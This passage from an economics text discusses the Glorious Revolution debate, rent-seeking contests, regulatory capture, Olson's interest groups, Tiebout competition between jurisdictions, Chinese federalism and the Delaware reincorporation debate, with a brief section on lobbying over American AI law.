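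The growth of the debt is better evidence for North and Weingast. War explains why William wanted to borrow, but earlier kings had also fought wars and had never been able to borrow on this scale. However, Britain was catching up with Holland, and Sussman and Yafeh found that its debt per head stayed below Holland's until about 1780. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. Lenders may well wait to see whether a new constitution survives a few crises, but the theory is hard to refute if their response can take forty years.

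Other scholars question whether 1688 was a turning point. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts North and Weingast's account of deliberate design with Hayek's view that the changes of the late seventeenth century merely summed up earlier developments, and in his subtitle he calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, points out that sustained growth began in the seventeenth century and that institutions able to constrain the monarch, such as Parliament, date from the Middle Ages. He adds that similar institutions arose elsewhere in Europe, but that by the eighteenth century only England combined them with a highly capable state. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a turning point but identifies a different set of reforms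 from North and Weingast's.

Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, a magazine essay, also treats 1688 as decisive, but for nearly the opposite reason. North and Weingast credit the revolution with giving more people a veto, whereas the essay credits it with removing vetoes that had held back growth for centuries. Both could be right if the vetoes concerned different things. The king could be unable to seize a merchant's savings while Parliament could overrule a landowner who blocked a canal. In that case, some of the benefit came from the state's power to override property rights, which a theory based only on securing those rights leaves out.

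A more modest version of the original claim remains. After 1688 the English government could borrow on a new scale, and Parliament's control of taxes and loans probably helped, but Parliament had for centuries been acquiring the means to restrain kings. By 2009 North and Weingast themselves described the revolution as one step among many.

### Theory or description?

North and colleagues wrote in their preface that they were not offering a formal model with explicit tests, and that their historical cases illustrate the framework but do not prove it. They did present growth statistics for 1950 to 2004. Countries with income per head above $20,000 in 2000, excluding oil states, grew in 84 per cent of years, by an average of 3.9 per cent in those years. Poorer countries grew in only 66 per cent of years, though by a higher average of 5.4 per cent. In the other years, incomes fell by 2.3 per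 cent in the rich group and 4.9 per cent in the poor one. These figures imply average growth of about 2.9 per cent a year for the rich and 1.9 per cent for the poor.

Poor countries therefore stay poor mainly because their economies shrink so often, as one would expect if shocks keep upsetting the bargains that hold their elites together. But North and colleagues sorted countries by their income near the end of the period. A country whose economy had often shrunk was less likely to be rich by then, so the sorting itself produces part of the pattern.

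They also hold that open markets and open politics support each other, and that neither lasts long alone. In their own table, however, Singapore had the seventh-highest income in the world in 2000 but ranked 109th for democracy. This counts against any claim that open markets and open politics must go together, though one city-state does not refute a general tendency.

The account of peace in limited-access orders is harder to test. If a country stays peaceful, one can say that its privileges matched the strength of its armed groups, and if war breaks out, that they did not. A prediction would require measuring both the privileges and the strength beforehand. Even without such measurements, historians can use the framework to decide what to look for. In *England*, Hough and Grier use a later version of it to explain why the Glorious Revolution happened, a question they say the 1989 article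 ignored. Their subtitle refers to an alliance between merchants and the navy that gained strength after 1600. Their explanation adds something to the history, but they chose it already knowing the outcome.

The claim about reform can be tested. If privileges keep the peace, abolishing monopolies should lead to violence more often in countries that do not meet the doorstep conditions than in countries that do. Researchers would have to classify the countries without knowing what happened after the reforms, and account for governments often attempting such reforms when they are already in trouble. If the two groups turned out equally peaceful, the central argument of *Violence and Social Orders* would be seriously weakened.

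## Tullock, Stigler and Olson: competition to write the rules

A privilege that keeps a warlord peaceful is also a prize others want to win, as is any rule that makes some people richer than others. In 1967 Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, pointed out that the time and money people spend trying to win such prizes are a loss to society. The economist Anne Krueger later called this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a transfer or privilege instead of producing something.

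### A licence to sell salt

Suppose a king will grant one trader the sole right to sell salt. A sack costs 10 to supply, and at a price of *P* people buy 30 − *P* sacks. Under competition the price is 10 and they buy 20 sacks. A monopolist does best by charging 20, selling 10 sacks for a profit of 100.

The buyers lose 150. Of this, 100 is the extra they pay for the 10 sacks they still buy, and it goes to the monopolist. The other 50 is what they would have gained from the 10 sacks they no longer buy, and nobody receives it. This 50 is the ordinary loss from monopoly, which economists draw as a triangle on a graph of demand. They used to ignore the monopolist's 100, a rectangle on the same graph, because it only changes hands. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, explain that in Tullock's original formulation the rectangle is wasted too, because rivals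 spend a dollar to capture a dollar.

Tullock's 1980 model of the contest shows when this happens. Each rival's chance of winning equals his share of total spending, much as arms determined shares of the harvest in the model of Ann and Ben. If the licence is worth *V*, a trader who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* can expect to gain *xV*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. He spends more until an extra coin adds only one coin to his expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all *n* traders are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*. Each then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows the results for a licence worth 100.

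| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain | Waste including the lost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 130 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 140 |

With ten rivals, the contest wastes more than the monopoly does. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, explain that if the biggest spender always wins, instead of just having the best chance, the rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, however many there are. Their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize because the losers do not get their money back. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that this happens half the time with two rivals.

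These figures assume that the spending uses up something useful, such as lawyers' time. A bribe only transfers money from one person to another. But if officials collect large bribes, people will spend years qualifying for official posts, so part of the waste reappears in the competition for those jobs.

### Import licences in India and Turkey

That last argument comes from Krueger's 1974 article *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, about countries that limited imports by licence. Anyone with a licence could buy goods cheaply abroad and sell them for much more at home. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, owners had a reason to build capacity they would leave idle. Where every applicant received a share, too many small wholesalers went into business. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital and hired officials' relatives.

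Krueger estimated that rents in India came to 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of this. A government committee had reported that licences were worth one to five times their face value, but she used a lower figure, 75 per cent of the value of the year's imports.

For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had prices for a sample of goods that covered about a tenth of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, but wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. She allowed the wholesalers a normal markup of 50 per cent, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences. Applied to all imports, this came to about 15 per cent of national product. The result depends heavily on the markup. If wholesalers had needed 100 per cent to cover their costs, the same calculation would give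 about 7.5 per cent.

She measured the size of the prizes, not what people spent to win them. The two are equal only if competition uses up the prizes' whole value, which she thought likely but could not observe. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, made the same assumption, counted rents from controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade, and estimated the total at 30 to 45 per cent of national product for 1980–81. India is unlikely to have wasted that much of its output in this way, so such figures are better read as upper limits.

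Krueger also noticed that any government that keeps such controls must choose between letting everyone compete for the licences, which wastes resources, and giving them all to one importer, which wastes less but is plain favouritism.

### What clever people do all day

Krueger imagined a range of economies. At one end there are no restrictions, and entrepreneurs get rich by adopting new technology or foreseeing what customers will want. At the other end regulation covers everything, and they can get rich only by obtaining favours.

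In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), the American economist William Baumol based a theory of history on the claim that the supply of enterprising people varies less between societies than the uses they find for their talents, which depend on what the rules reward. In ancient Rome, men of standing could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending and public office, and they left most trade to freed slaves. In imperial China, ambitious families prepared their sons for the civil service examinations because officials could collect bribes, while merchants risked losing their property to the state. In the early Middle Ages, seizing a neighbour's castle was often the way to grow rich.

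North makes the same point about organisations in his remark about pirates. Baumol's version offers some hope, because a country can change its rules much faster than its people's character. However, his evidence consists of historical examples he chose himself, and the number of entrepreneurs in ancient Rome cannot be known. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny tested the theory with modern data in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) and found that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster, while those with more law students, as a share of the total, grew more slowly. This fits the theory, but a growing economy also needs more engineers, and many lawyers draft the contracts that trade depends on.

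### Stigler's market for regulation

Tullock's account of the contest leaves open who will win it. The Chicago economist George Stigler proposed an answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Most economists then believed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler had found little sign that regulation lowered electricity prices, and asked why such rules survive if they fail at their purpose. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, summarise his thesis that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself, and officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this capture, which means that those a rule or regulator is meant to constrain have gained control of it. Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

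Stigler thought firms want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against newcomers, restrictions on substitutes and fixed prices. A subsidy is often the least attractive of these, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. Firms can also gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals more. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, mention that Hewlett-Packard pressed for stricter environmental controls for this reason.

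Stigler tested the theory on American states' limits on the size and weight of trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser in states where farmers relied more on trucks, and stricter where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so competed more directly with trucks. He also found some sign that states licensed the larger occupations earlier, though he admitted these results were "not robust".

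Neither test rules out the older view that regulation serves the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note that railway journeys may be long in sparsely populated areas, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Likewise, the states where an occupation had the most customers to protect may have been the first to license it.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the controls on airlines, trucking and natural gas that Stigler's theory predicted industries would keep. The economist Sam Peltzman, who worked for President Nixon's economic advisers in 1970–71, describes in Lancieri and colleagues' collection how an earlier attempt failed. His committee wanted more competition in freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railways and the shippers, who stood to gain, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, explained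 to the committee that nearly every member had truckers and a union branch in his district, and the plan was dropped. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform his advisers' highest priority, and all of it became law within five years.

Peltzman's explanation is that the old system had become too expensive. Inflation made falling freight prices politically attractive, and Congress was paying billions to keep a bankrupt railway running. He concludes that Stigler's theory explains what happens inside a regulatory system much better than why governments create or abolish one. Industries have often fought new regulation, including the labour laws of the 1930s, and then tried to influence it after it was introduced. This more limited theory of capture fits the evidence better than the claim that industries acquire their regulators.

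### Why the few organise

Peltzman's silent shippers illustrate a problem Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff would bring five steelmakers 10 million dollars each and cost ten million households 6 dollars each. The households would lose 60 million dollars and the steelmakers would gain only 50 million. If a campaign for the tariff cost 1 million, one steelmaker would pay for it even if the other four contributed nothing. No household would pay for a campaign against the tariff to save 6 dollars.

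Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have, such as cheap insurance, or if they punish those who stay out. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reviews the theory Olson built on this idea in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Even small groups take time to organise, so stable countries accumulate more organised groups. Olson called these groups distributional coalitions because they try to increase their own share of income rather than total income.

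A coalition whose members earn 1 per cent of national income pays the whole cost of lobbying for faster growth but receives only 1 per cent of the benefit. If it lobbies instead for a privilege worth 1 million to its members, they bear only 1 per cent of the damage to the economy, so they gain unless the damage exceeds 100 million. If they earned half of national income, they would lose once the damage exceeded 2 million. Olson's stationary bandit restrains himself for the same reason, since he owns a large part of the harvest he might ruin.

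Olson also expected coalitions to slow growth by taking decisions more slowly than their members would and by delaying new technology, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021). If a dictator or an invader had destroyed a country's coalitions, the country should therefore grow quickly once it became stable again. West Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945, but both were also rebuilding bombed factories and catching up with American technology.

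Olson compared American states statistically. He counted each state's age from its admission to the Union, or from the end of the Civil War if it had joined the Confederacy, assuming that Reconstruction had rebuilt its institutions. Older states had more union members and slower growth. But the former Confederate states were also poorer, and poor regions often grow faster while they catch up. According to *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?*, by Brace, Cohen and colleagues, Gray and Lowery measured interest groups more thoroughly and found effects quite unlike those Olson expected. Brace and Cohen replied that Gray and Lowery's model of growth was wrong.

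Comparisons of countries also give conflicting results. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted interest groups in 86 countries at two dates and found slower growth in countries with more of them. *Groups, Growth and Trust* looked instead at how many people belong to associations and found little support for Olson. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since associations include choirs, which don't seek tariffs, as well as steel lobbies, which do. Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the “Rise and Decline” of Growth*, add that countries with more groups have steadier growth.

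Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works and concluded that they generally support Olson's theory, though by no means universally. Only a handful directly tested whether stable countries accumulate interest groups. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, points out that groups may multiply because a country grows richer, not because it stays stable. Rich countries tend to grow more slowly than those catching up, so countries with more groups could grow more slowly even if the groups did no harm.

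### The missing money

The contest model predicts that if governments hand out prizes worth billions, people will spend billions to win them. Tullock noticed that spending on lobbying in America seemed far too small to fit this prediction, and he tried for years to explain why.

One of Tullock's explanations for low spending on lobbying was that politicians have to hide what they give away. In an example that Hillman and Ursprung retell, a city that wants to please its bus drivers runs extra buses on routes with few passengers, because voters would object if it simply raised the drivers' pay. If the buses cost 10 million but the drivers gain only 2 million, people will compete for only the 2 million. There is less rent-seeking, but the city wastes 8 million on nearly empty buses. Low spending on lobbying therefore doesn't prove that the privileges are harmless.

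Tullock's other explanation was Olson's, that groups do most of the lobbying and their members leave the cost to one another. Hillman and Ursprung show how large this effect can be. If two groups of 1,000 people compete for something worth 1 to every member of the winning group, such as the site of a park, each person compares the cost of contributing with only her own benefit. When each member of one group values the park at *v* and each member of the other at *w*, total spending is *vw*/(*v* + *w*), which is one half here because both values are 1. Two individuals competing for a prize worth 1,000 would spend 500 in total. Group size does not appear in the formula, so a larger group spends no more than a smaller one.

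This explains the small amount of lobbying for parks better than the small amount for tariffs. A few large firms can organise, as Olson stressed, and they can divide a tariff's profits according to what each contributed. The explanation also applies less to autocracies, where a single businessman can ask the ruler for a favour. Hillman and Ursprung suggest looking for the missing rent-seekers there. There is little evidence of where they are, because governments do not publish accounts of the favours they grant. Researchers have instead counted lawyers and golf courses in capital cities.

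Some studies of the returns to lobbying make the puzzle look worse. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Alexander, Mazza and Scholz found that companies that lobbied for a temporary American tax cut on profits brought home from abroad saved about 220 dollars for every dollar they spent. But that figure is the return to lobbying only if Congress would not have passed the tax cut otherwise, and it leaves out campaigns that failed. If the lobbying had raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, each dollar would have earned 2.20 dollars on average.

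Karam Kang tried to estimate that change in probability in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She used energy bills that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the average return was over 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much. That return is good but not extraordinary, and the puzzle is much smaller if lobbying only slightly improves the chance of getting the desired result.

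### Leave it to competition, or bind the legislature?

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, thought that political competition limits the damage. If one way of giving farmers 10 million costs taxpayers 11 million and another costs them 20 million, taxpayers will fight harder against the second, so wasteful transfers should tend to lose. Donald Wittman went further and argued that voters are well enough informed to choose efficient policies whatever the lobbies spend.

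Hillman and Ursprung point out that Becker counted spending on political pressure as a cost to the groups but not to society, although he acknowledged in 1985 that a full account should subtract it. The economist Toke Aidt noted in 2003 that Becker's conclusion follows only if every group is organised and active, and taxpayers often have good reason to stay passive. The trucking reform suggests that Becker is right about very expensive policies in the long run. But Congress had put trucking under federal control in 1935, and the policy's cost did not outweigh the lobby's influence until 1980.

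The only remedy Stigler offered was a change in political support. He thought blaming regulators for serving railways was as pointless as blaming a grocer for selling groceries. Buchanan agreed that preaching was useless. Van den Hauwe (1999), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy and Law and Economics*, describes Buchanan's view that politicians who ignore special interests do not survive, so reformers should change the rules under which politicians compete.

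In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed such a rule, which they called generality. It lets a majority pass any law that treats everyone alike, without singling out groups for benefits or burdens. Suppose there are ten industries, and a tariff for any one of them brings it 10 and costs the ten together 15, spread evenly. If only one industry has a tariff, it gains 8.5 on balance. If all ten have tariffs, each gains 10, loses 15 and ends up 5 worse off. Every industry would therefore lobby for a tariff of its own and vote against tariffs for all. If the constitution allowed only tariffs for all, no industry would have a reason to lobby for them.

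Generality, the requirement that laws treat everyone alike, is the most promising remedy in the literature, because it removes the gain from lobbying and does not depend on anyone's restraint. It is much easier to apply to taxes and tariffs than to other laws. Safety rules for chemical plants have to single out chemical plants, and disability pensions have to be limited to disabled people. Judges would have to decide which distinctions are reasonable, and lobbies would then try to influence the judges. Generality also conflicts with Buchanan's earlier test of unanimous consent. Under that test, a manufacturer gives up his tariff only if the others pay him to, but generality forbids a payment to one manufacturer.

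### Lobbying over AI law

Recent American disputes over AI regulation show how these theories fare in a new industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors favoured the ban. It would have limited who could regulate them, which can be worth more than any single exemption. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

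Becker would have expected the losers to fight back, and they did. But these opponents were already organised, and they were defending their own powers as well as the public. We can therefore learn little from the vote about how voters would fare without such allies.

The industry was also divided. In August 2025 backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than 100 million dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are large for a campaign but tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that technology companies were investing in AI each year, as Tullock's puzzle would lead one to expect. We cannot tell from the sums whether a donor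 wanted a privilege, believed that its preferred law would be better for everyone, or both.

Stigler's theory predicts rules that protect established firms from newcomers. California's AI safety law of September 2025 does nearly the reverse by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small firms may have won an exemption, or legislators may have judged that the largest developers build the most dangerous systems. A strict generality rule would forbid the threshold in either case, unless a judge could tell which explanation was true.

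## Competition between jurisdictions and the right to leave

People who cannot outvote a lobby may still be able to move away from it. If the king's salt monopoly costs a family more than moving to the next kingdom, the family can leave, and the king loses its taxes. A king who expects this has a reason to keep salt cheap, even without elections or a constitution that binds him. On this view, rules improve where people and capital can cross a border to escape bad ones.

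### Moving instead of voting

The economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods. People who want a park have a reason to hide that preference, as Wicksell's third villager had with the bridge. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this holds for national spending but need not hold for local services. He compared choosing a suburb to a shopping trip. A family weighs schools, police, beaches and taxes, and because it can have the combination it prefers only by living where it is offered, its choice of home reveals what it wants.

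His model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People move freely to the community that suits them best.
2. They know what each community offers and what it charges.
3. There are many communities.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Tiebout imagined that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm another community.
6. For each pattern of services, there is a population at which the cost per head is lowest.
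7. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose some.

The sixth assumption requires each town to have some resource it cannot expand. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach to satisfy them. If it has 600 yards, it cannot double its population, because 26,000 people would need 1,000. Latecomers have to settle for another town, and they lose less the more similar it is. Tiebout admitted that without such a limit, the model might end with each person as his own municipal government.

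Moving also has costs. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach, but a resident who never swims will leave only if the tax he saves outweighs the cost of moving. Tiebout acknowledged these costs, and he accepted that real people have neither perfect knowledge nor perfect mobility. Competition between towns may work even so. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone, much as a few careful shoppers keep a supermarket's prices down for the rest.

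### Trying out laws side by side

In Tiebout's model, families choose among services that already exist. Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, were more interested in how governments find better rules. They applied Hayek's idea that competition is a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which bankruptcy law will work best, but several countries can try different ones. People and money move towards the countries whose laws work better, and other countries copy those laws. This restores some of the room for experiment that Hayek thought uniform state law lacked.

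Vanberg and Kerber did not expect competition between jurisdictions to work as well as competition between shops. People who emigrate lose the benefit of skills and knowledge that are useful only at home, and money moves more easily than its owners do. Politicians also have only a weak incentive to look for good laws, because the gains go to the whole population, and especially to landowners, whereas the owner of a firm keeps the profit from a good idea.

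Governments can compete by improving their courts and schools, but they can also compete in harmful ways, such as subsidising exports, confiscating property, forbidding their citizens to leave or starting a war. Vanberg and Kerber therefore wanted rules for competition between governments, as the Freiburg School had wanted them for competition between firms. These rules would protect the freedom to move. They might also let regions secede, since there is no unclaimed land left on which to found a new state. Finally, they would stop governments from forming cartels, and Vanberg and Kerber suggested that the European Union's efforts to harmonise its members' laws were partly such a cartel.

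### Two towns on a river

Suppose East and West are towns with ten workshops each. Each workshop pays its town hall 2 a year in tax. Both towns also require a useless yearly inspection that costs each workshop 3, of which the town hall keeps 1 as profit. Moving to the other town would cost a workshop the equivalent of 2 a year, so if only one town abolishes the inspection, all twenty workshops end up there. The table gives the town halls' incomes, with East's first.

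| | West inspects | West abolishes |
|---|---|---|
| **East inspects** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **East abolishes** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Each town hall is better off abolishing the inspection whatever the other does, so both abolish it. They lose 10 each, but the workshops save 60 between them, for a net gain of 40. The town halls are in the same position as the paper mills that could not hold their cartel together, and the workshops benefit as the mills' customers did. If moving cost 4 instead of 2, no workshop would move and both inspections would survive.

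Now suppose that the inspection is useful because it stops each workshop from dumping waste that would do 5 of damage a year to a village downstream, outside both towns. The villagers pay no tax and have no vote in either town, so the table stays the same and both towns still abolish the inspection. The gain of 40 now comes with damage of 100, so competition causes a net loss of 60.

The outcome depends on who suffers the damage. If the waste harmed the town's own voters and the town hall took this into account, a workshop without inspection would be worth 2 − 5 = −3 to the town, so the town would keep the inspection even if every workshop left.

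An agreement between the towns to keep inspecting would be a remedy if it protected a village downstream, and a harmful cartel if there were no such village. Vanberg and Kerber warned that governments often cite harm to outsiders as an excuse for collusion. They are probably right, but the only way to tell is to check whether outsiders are harmed in the particular case. Tiebout noted that a town gains when its neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour's policing is poor, and he thought that large effects of this kind might justify joint government.

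### Sinn's objection

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn regards such failures as normal. In *The New Systems Competition* (2004), he argued that states have taken over the activities that private markets perform badly, which he called the Selection Principle. If so, there is little reason to expect a market among states to perform them well.

One of his examples is the welfare state, which he sees as insurance against bad luck in life. Private companies cannot sell this insurance, because only adults can sign a contract, and adults already know roughly how lucky they have been. A state can make everyone join, but if people can emigrate, the successful may leave once they know they will be paying, and the poor may arrive from countries with lower benefits. In Buchanan's terms, a veil of uncertainty produces fair rules only if people cannot leave once they learn their own position. Each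 country then has a reason to treat the poor a little worse than its neighbours do. If all do so, nobody moves and everyone has less insurance.

Sinn cited New York, where welfare rose from 12.5 to 23 per cent of the city's budget during John Lindsay's first term as mayor in the late 1960s. He argued that this attracted poor people from all over America and led to the city's near-bankruptcy in 1975. One city in a troubled decade is weak evidence. He also predicted that Europe would gradually dismantle its welfare states over decades. They are still large more than twenty years later, although the prediction could still come true.

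Sinn's second example concerns who pays for infrastructure. Suppose two countries compete for twenty firms, and each country has a port that costs 100 a year however many firms use it, plus 2 in wear for each firm. Each country gains by accepting any firm that pays slightly more than 2, so the tax falls to about 2 per firm. This covers the wear, but the people who cannot move pay the entire 100. They may still be glad to have the port if it raises their wages by more than that. Sinn conceded that the result is not inefficient, but it means that workers subsidise the owners of capital.

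Capital can move fast. In autumn 1987 the German government announced a 10 per cent tax on interest, withheld at source. Germany had a long-term capital inflow of 3 billion marks in the year before and an outflow of 95 billion in the year after. The government withdrew the tax four months after introducing it. Sinn also reported that labour's share of the tax burden in rich countries had risen from 45 per cent to nearly 60 over several decades. That figure is weaker evidence, because it includes social insurance contributions, which may have grown for reasons unrelated to capital mobility.

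In his third example, a bank regulator lets banks hold smaller reserves. The banks gain, but foreign lenders who could not judge the risk are in the same position as the village downstream, because they bear part of the loss if the banks fail.

Defenders of competition reply that it forces badly run countries to copy well-run ones. Sinn accepted this but answered that a policy can be efficient for each country and still bad for all of them together, as in the example, where both town halls chose correctly from their own point of view.

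Sinn's principle is less convincing as a description of what governments do. Krueger's import licences and the old American controls on trucking did not correct any obvious market failure, and the freedom to take one's business elsewhere is a good defence against such rules. One therefore has to judge competition between governments rule by rule. Sinn warned that the failure of such competition does not prove that the EU should intervene, because a central authority may do even worse.

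### Federalism with a common market

Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism helped protect markets in England and the United States by limiting what the central government could take. But federalism alone is not enough. An essay from the Hoover Institution lists the Dutch Republic, England and the United States as federations that were each the richest country of their time, although England was a federation only in a loose sense. It also lists India, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, federations that did much worse.

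*Federalism, Chinese Style*, by Weingast, Qian and Montinola, sets out five conditions for "market-preserving federalism". There must be at least two levels of government, each with its own sphere of authority. The central government must be unable to take back the powers of the lower ones at will. The lower governments must have the main responsibility for their economies. They must also belong to a common market that lets goods, workers and capital cross their borders, because a province that can shut out competing goods can exploit its own people as a national government might. Finally, every government must face a hard budget constraint, which means that nobody will rescue it if it overspends. Without this constraint, a province can ruin its firms and leave the central government to pay for the losses.

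They applied this to China, whose economy had grown by about 9 per cent a year for fifteen years without secure private property or independent courts. Local governments had gained power over their economies and competed for foreign investment, which rose from $4.5 billion in 1985 to $19.2 billion in 1992. Firms owned by townships and villages produced between a quarter and a third of industrial output by the end of 1992. Townships could not block imports from elsewhere or print money to save their firms. In 1989 about three million of these firms went bankrupt or were taken over by other firms, while the state rescued nearly all of its own loss-making enterprises.

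Russia also decentralised, and its local governments obstructed new firms. Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, explain the difference with a simple inequality. Suppose growth would bring in extra revenue *y*, of which local officials keep a share *a*, while protecting old firms or taking bribes brings them *b*. Let *p* be their chance of staying in office if they promote growth, divided by their chance if they block it. They promote growth if

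*p* × *a* × *y* > *b*.

Studies that Blanchard and Shleifer cite put *a* at about 0.8 for Chinese regions dealing with the centre, and at about 0.1 for Russian local governments dealing with their regions. If *y* is 10 and *b* is 4, Chinese officials choose growth whenever *p* is above one half, but Russian officials choose it only when *p* is above 4. In China the Communist Party could promote successful governors and dismiss the rest, so *p* was high. Russian governors faced elections that Moscow could hardly influence, and *p* was arguably below 1.

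This explanation fits badly with Weingast's. He thought that federalism works by restraining the centre, whereas in Blanchard and Shleifer's model it works because the centre can punish local officials. A governor competing for promotion also has to please Beijing more than the people who might move away. Decentralisation may not have caused the growth at all. In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?*, Cai and Treisman re-examined the main arguments for a causal link and found none of them convincing.

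Weingast and his co-authors noticed that Chinese provinces were putting up trade barriers and expected the practice to fade as people gained experience of markets, but thirty years later it had not. Davey, in *China moves to unite national market to curb cut-throat competition at home*, describes local governments that still protect and subsidise their own firms, because Beijing has judged officials mainly by growth since the 1980s. One result is excess capacity. In 2024 the world could make almost three times as many battery cells as it needed, and 85 per cent of that capacity was in China. Since April 2025 the national planning agency has revised or repealed some 2,300 local rules that broke national law.

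The Chinese government reported in June that open protectionism had declined significantly while some practices had become better hidden, according to MLex's *China reports 'phased' progress in building unified national market* (2026). Liu (2026), in *Breaking the Cycle of Local rat race Competition*, observes that localities which can no longer offer firms special policies now attract them with investment funds. As with Sinn's port, local taxpayers bear much of the cost of these subsidies, and the firms can leave.

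### A market in company law

American company law comes closest to Tiebout's model in practice. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs the relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has long been the most popular choice.

Reincorporation Tracker's *References & Further Reading* dates the debate about the results to 1974 to 1977. William Cary argued that managers choose the state of incorporation and states want the fees, so states race to the bottom by offering laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied that investors will pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them. Managers who need capital will therefore choose a state that protects shareholders, and states will race to the top.

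The studies of company value do not settle the matter. Roberta Romano found that share prices tended to rise when companies changed their state of incorporation. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar ones elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found this advantage only among small companies, and not after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states did better at keeping and attracting companies if their laws protected managers from takeovers, which supports Cary's view. According to SMU CGI, a corporate governance project, Bernard Black argued in 1990 that state laws differ so little, and companies can contract around so much of them, that the choice of state hardly matters.

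After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved to Texas, and other companies threatened to leave. In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which makes it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the people who control it. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that Delaware companies' shares then did 1.4 per cent worse on average than those of other companies, a loss of roughly $700 billion. The losses were concentrated in companies with powerful insiders. *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) makes a simpler comparison, without adjusting for differences such as size and industry, and leaves open the possibility that the law did shareholders no harm.

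If the first estimate is right, the episode went much as Cary would have predicted. Controlling shareholders could threaten to move the company, and they got the law they wanted. Other shareholders could sell, but only at a price that already reflected the new law.

The law did not stop the departures. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, but Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts twelve more large public companies that left in its latest period, which ends in mid-2026, most of them for Texas. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas in the first half of the year, compared with 36 in all of 2025, but the lawyers Anderson interviewed saw no mass exodus. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) wrote in February that Delaware was still gaining far more companies than it was losing.

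Some companies leave Delaware partly to save money. *DExit* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) mentions that TripAdvisor paid Delaware about $250,725 a year, while Nevada charges $500 for a licence. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* finds no statistically significant effect of recent moves on share prices, as Black would have expected. States may also compete by offering new legal forms, such as the entity for AI agents proposed in Delaware.

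### New cities with their own rules

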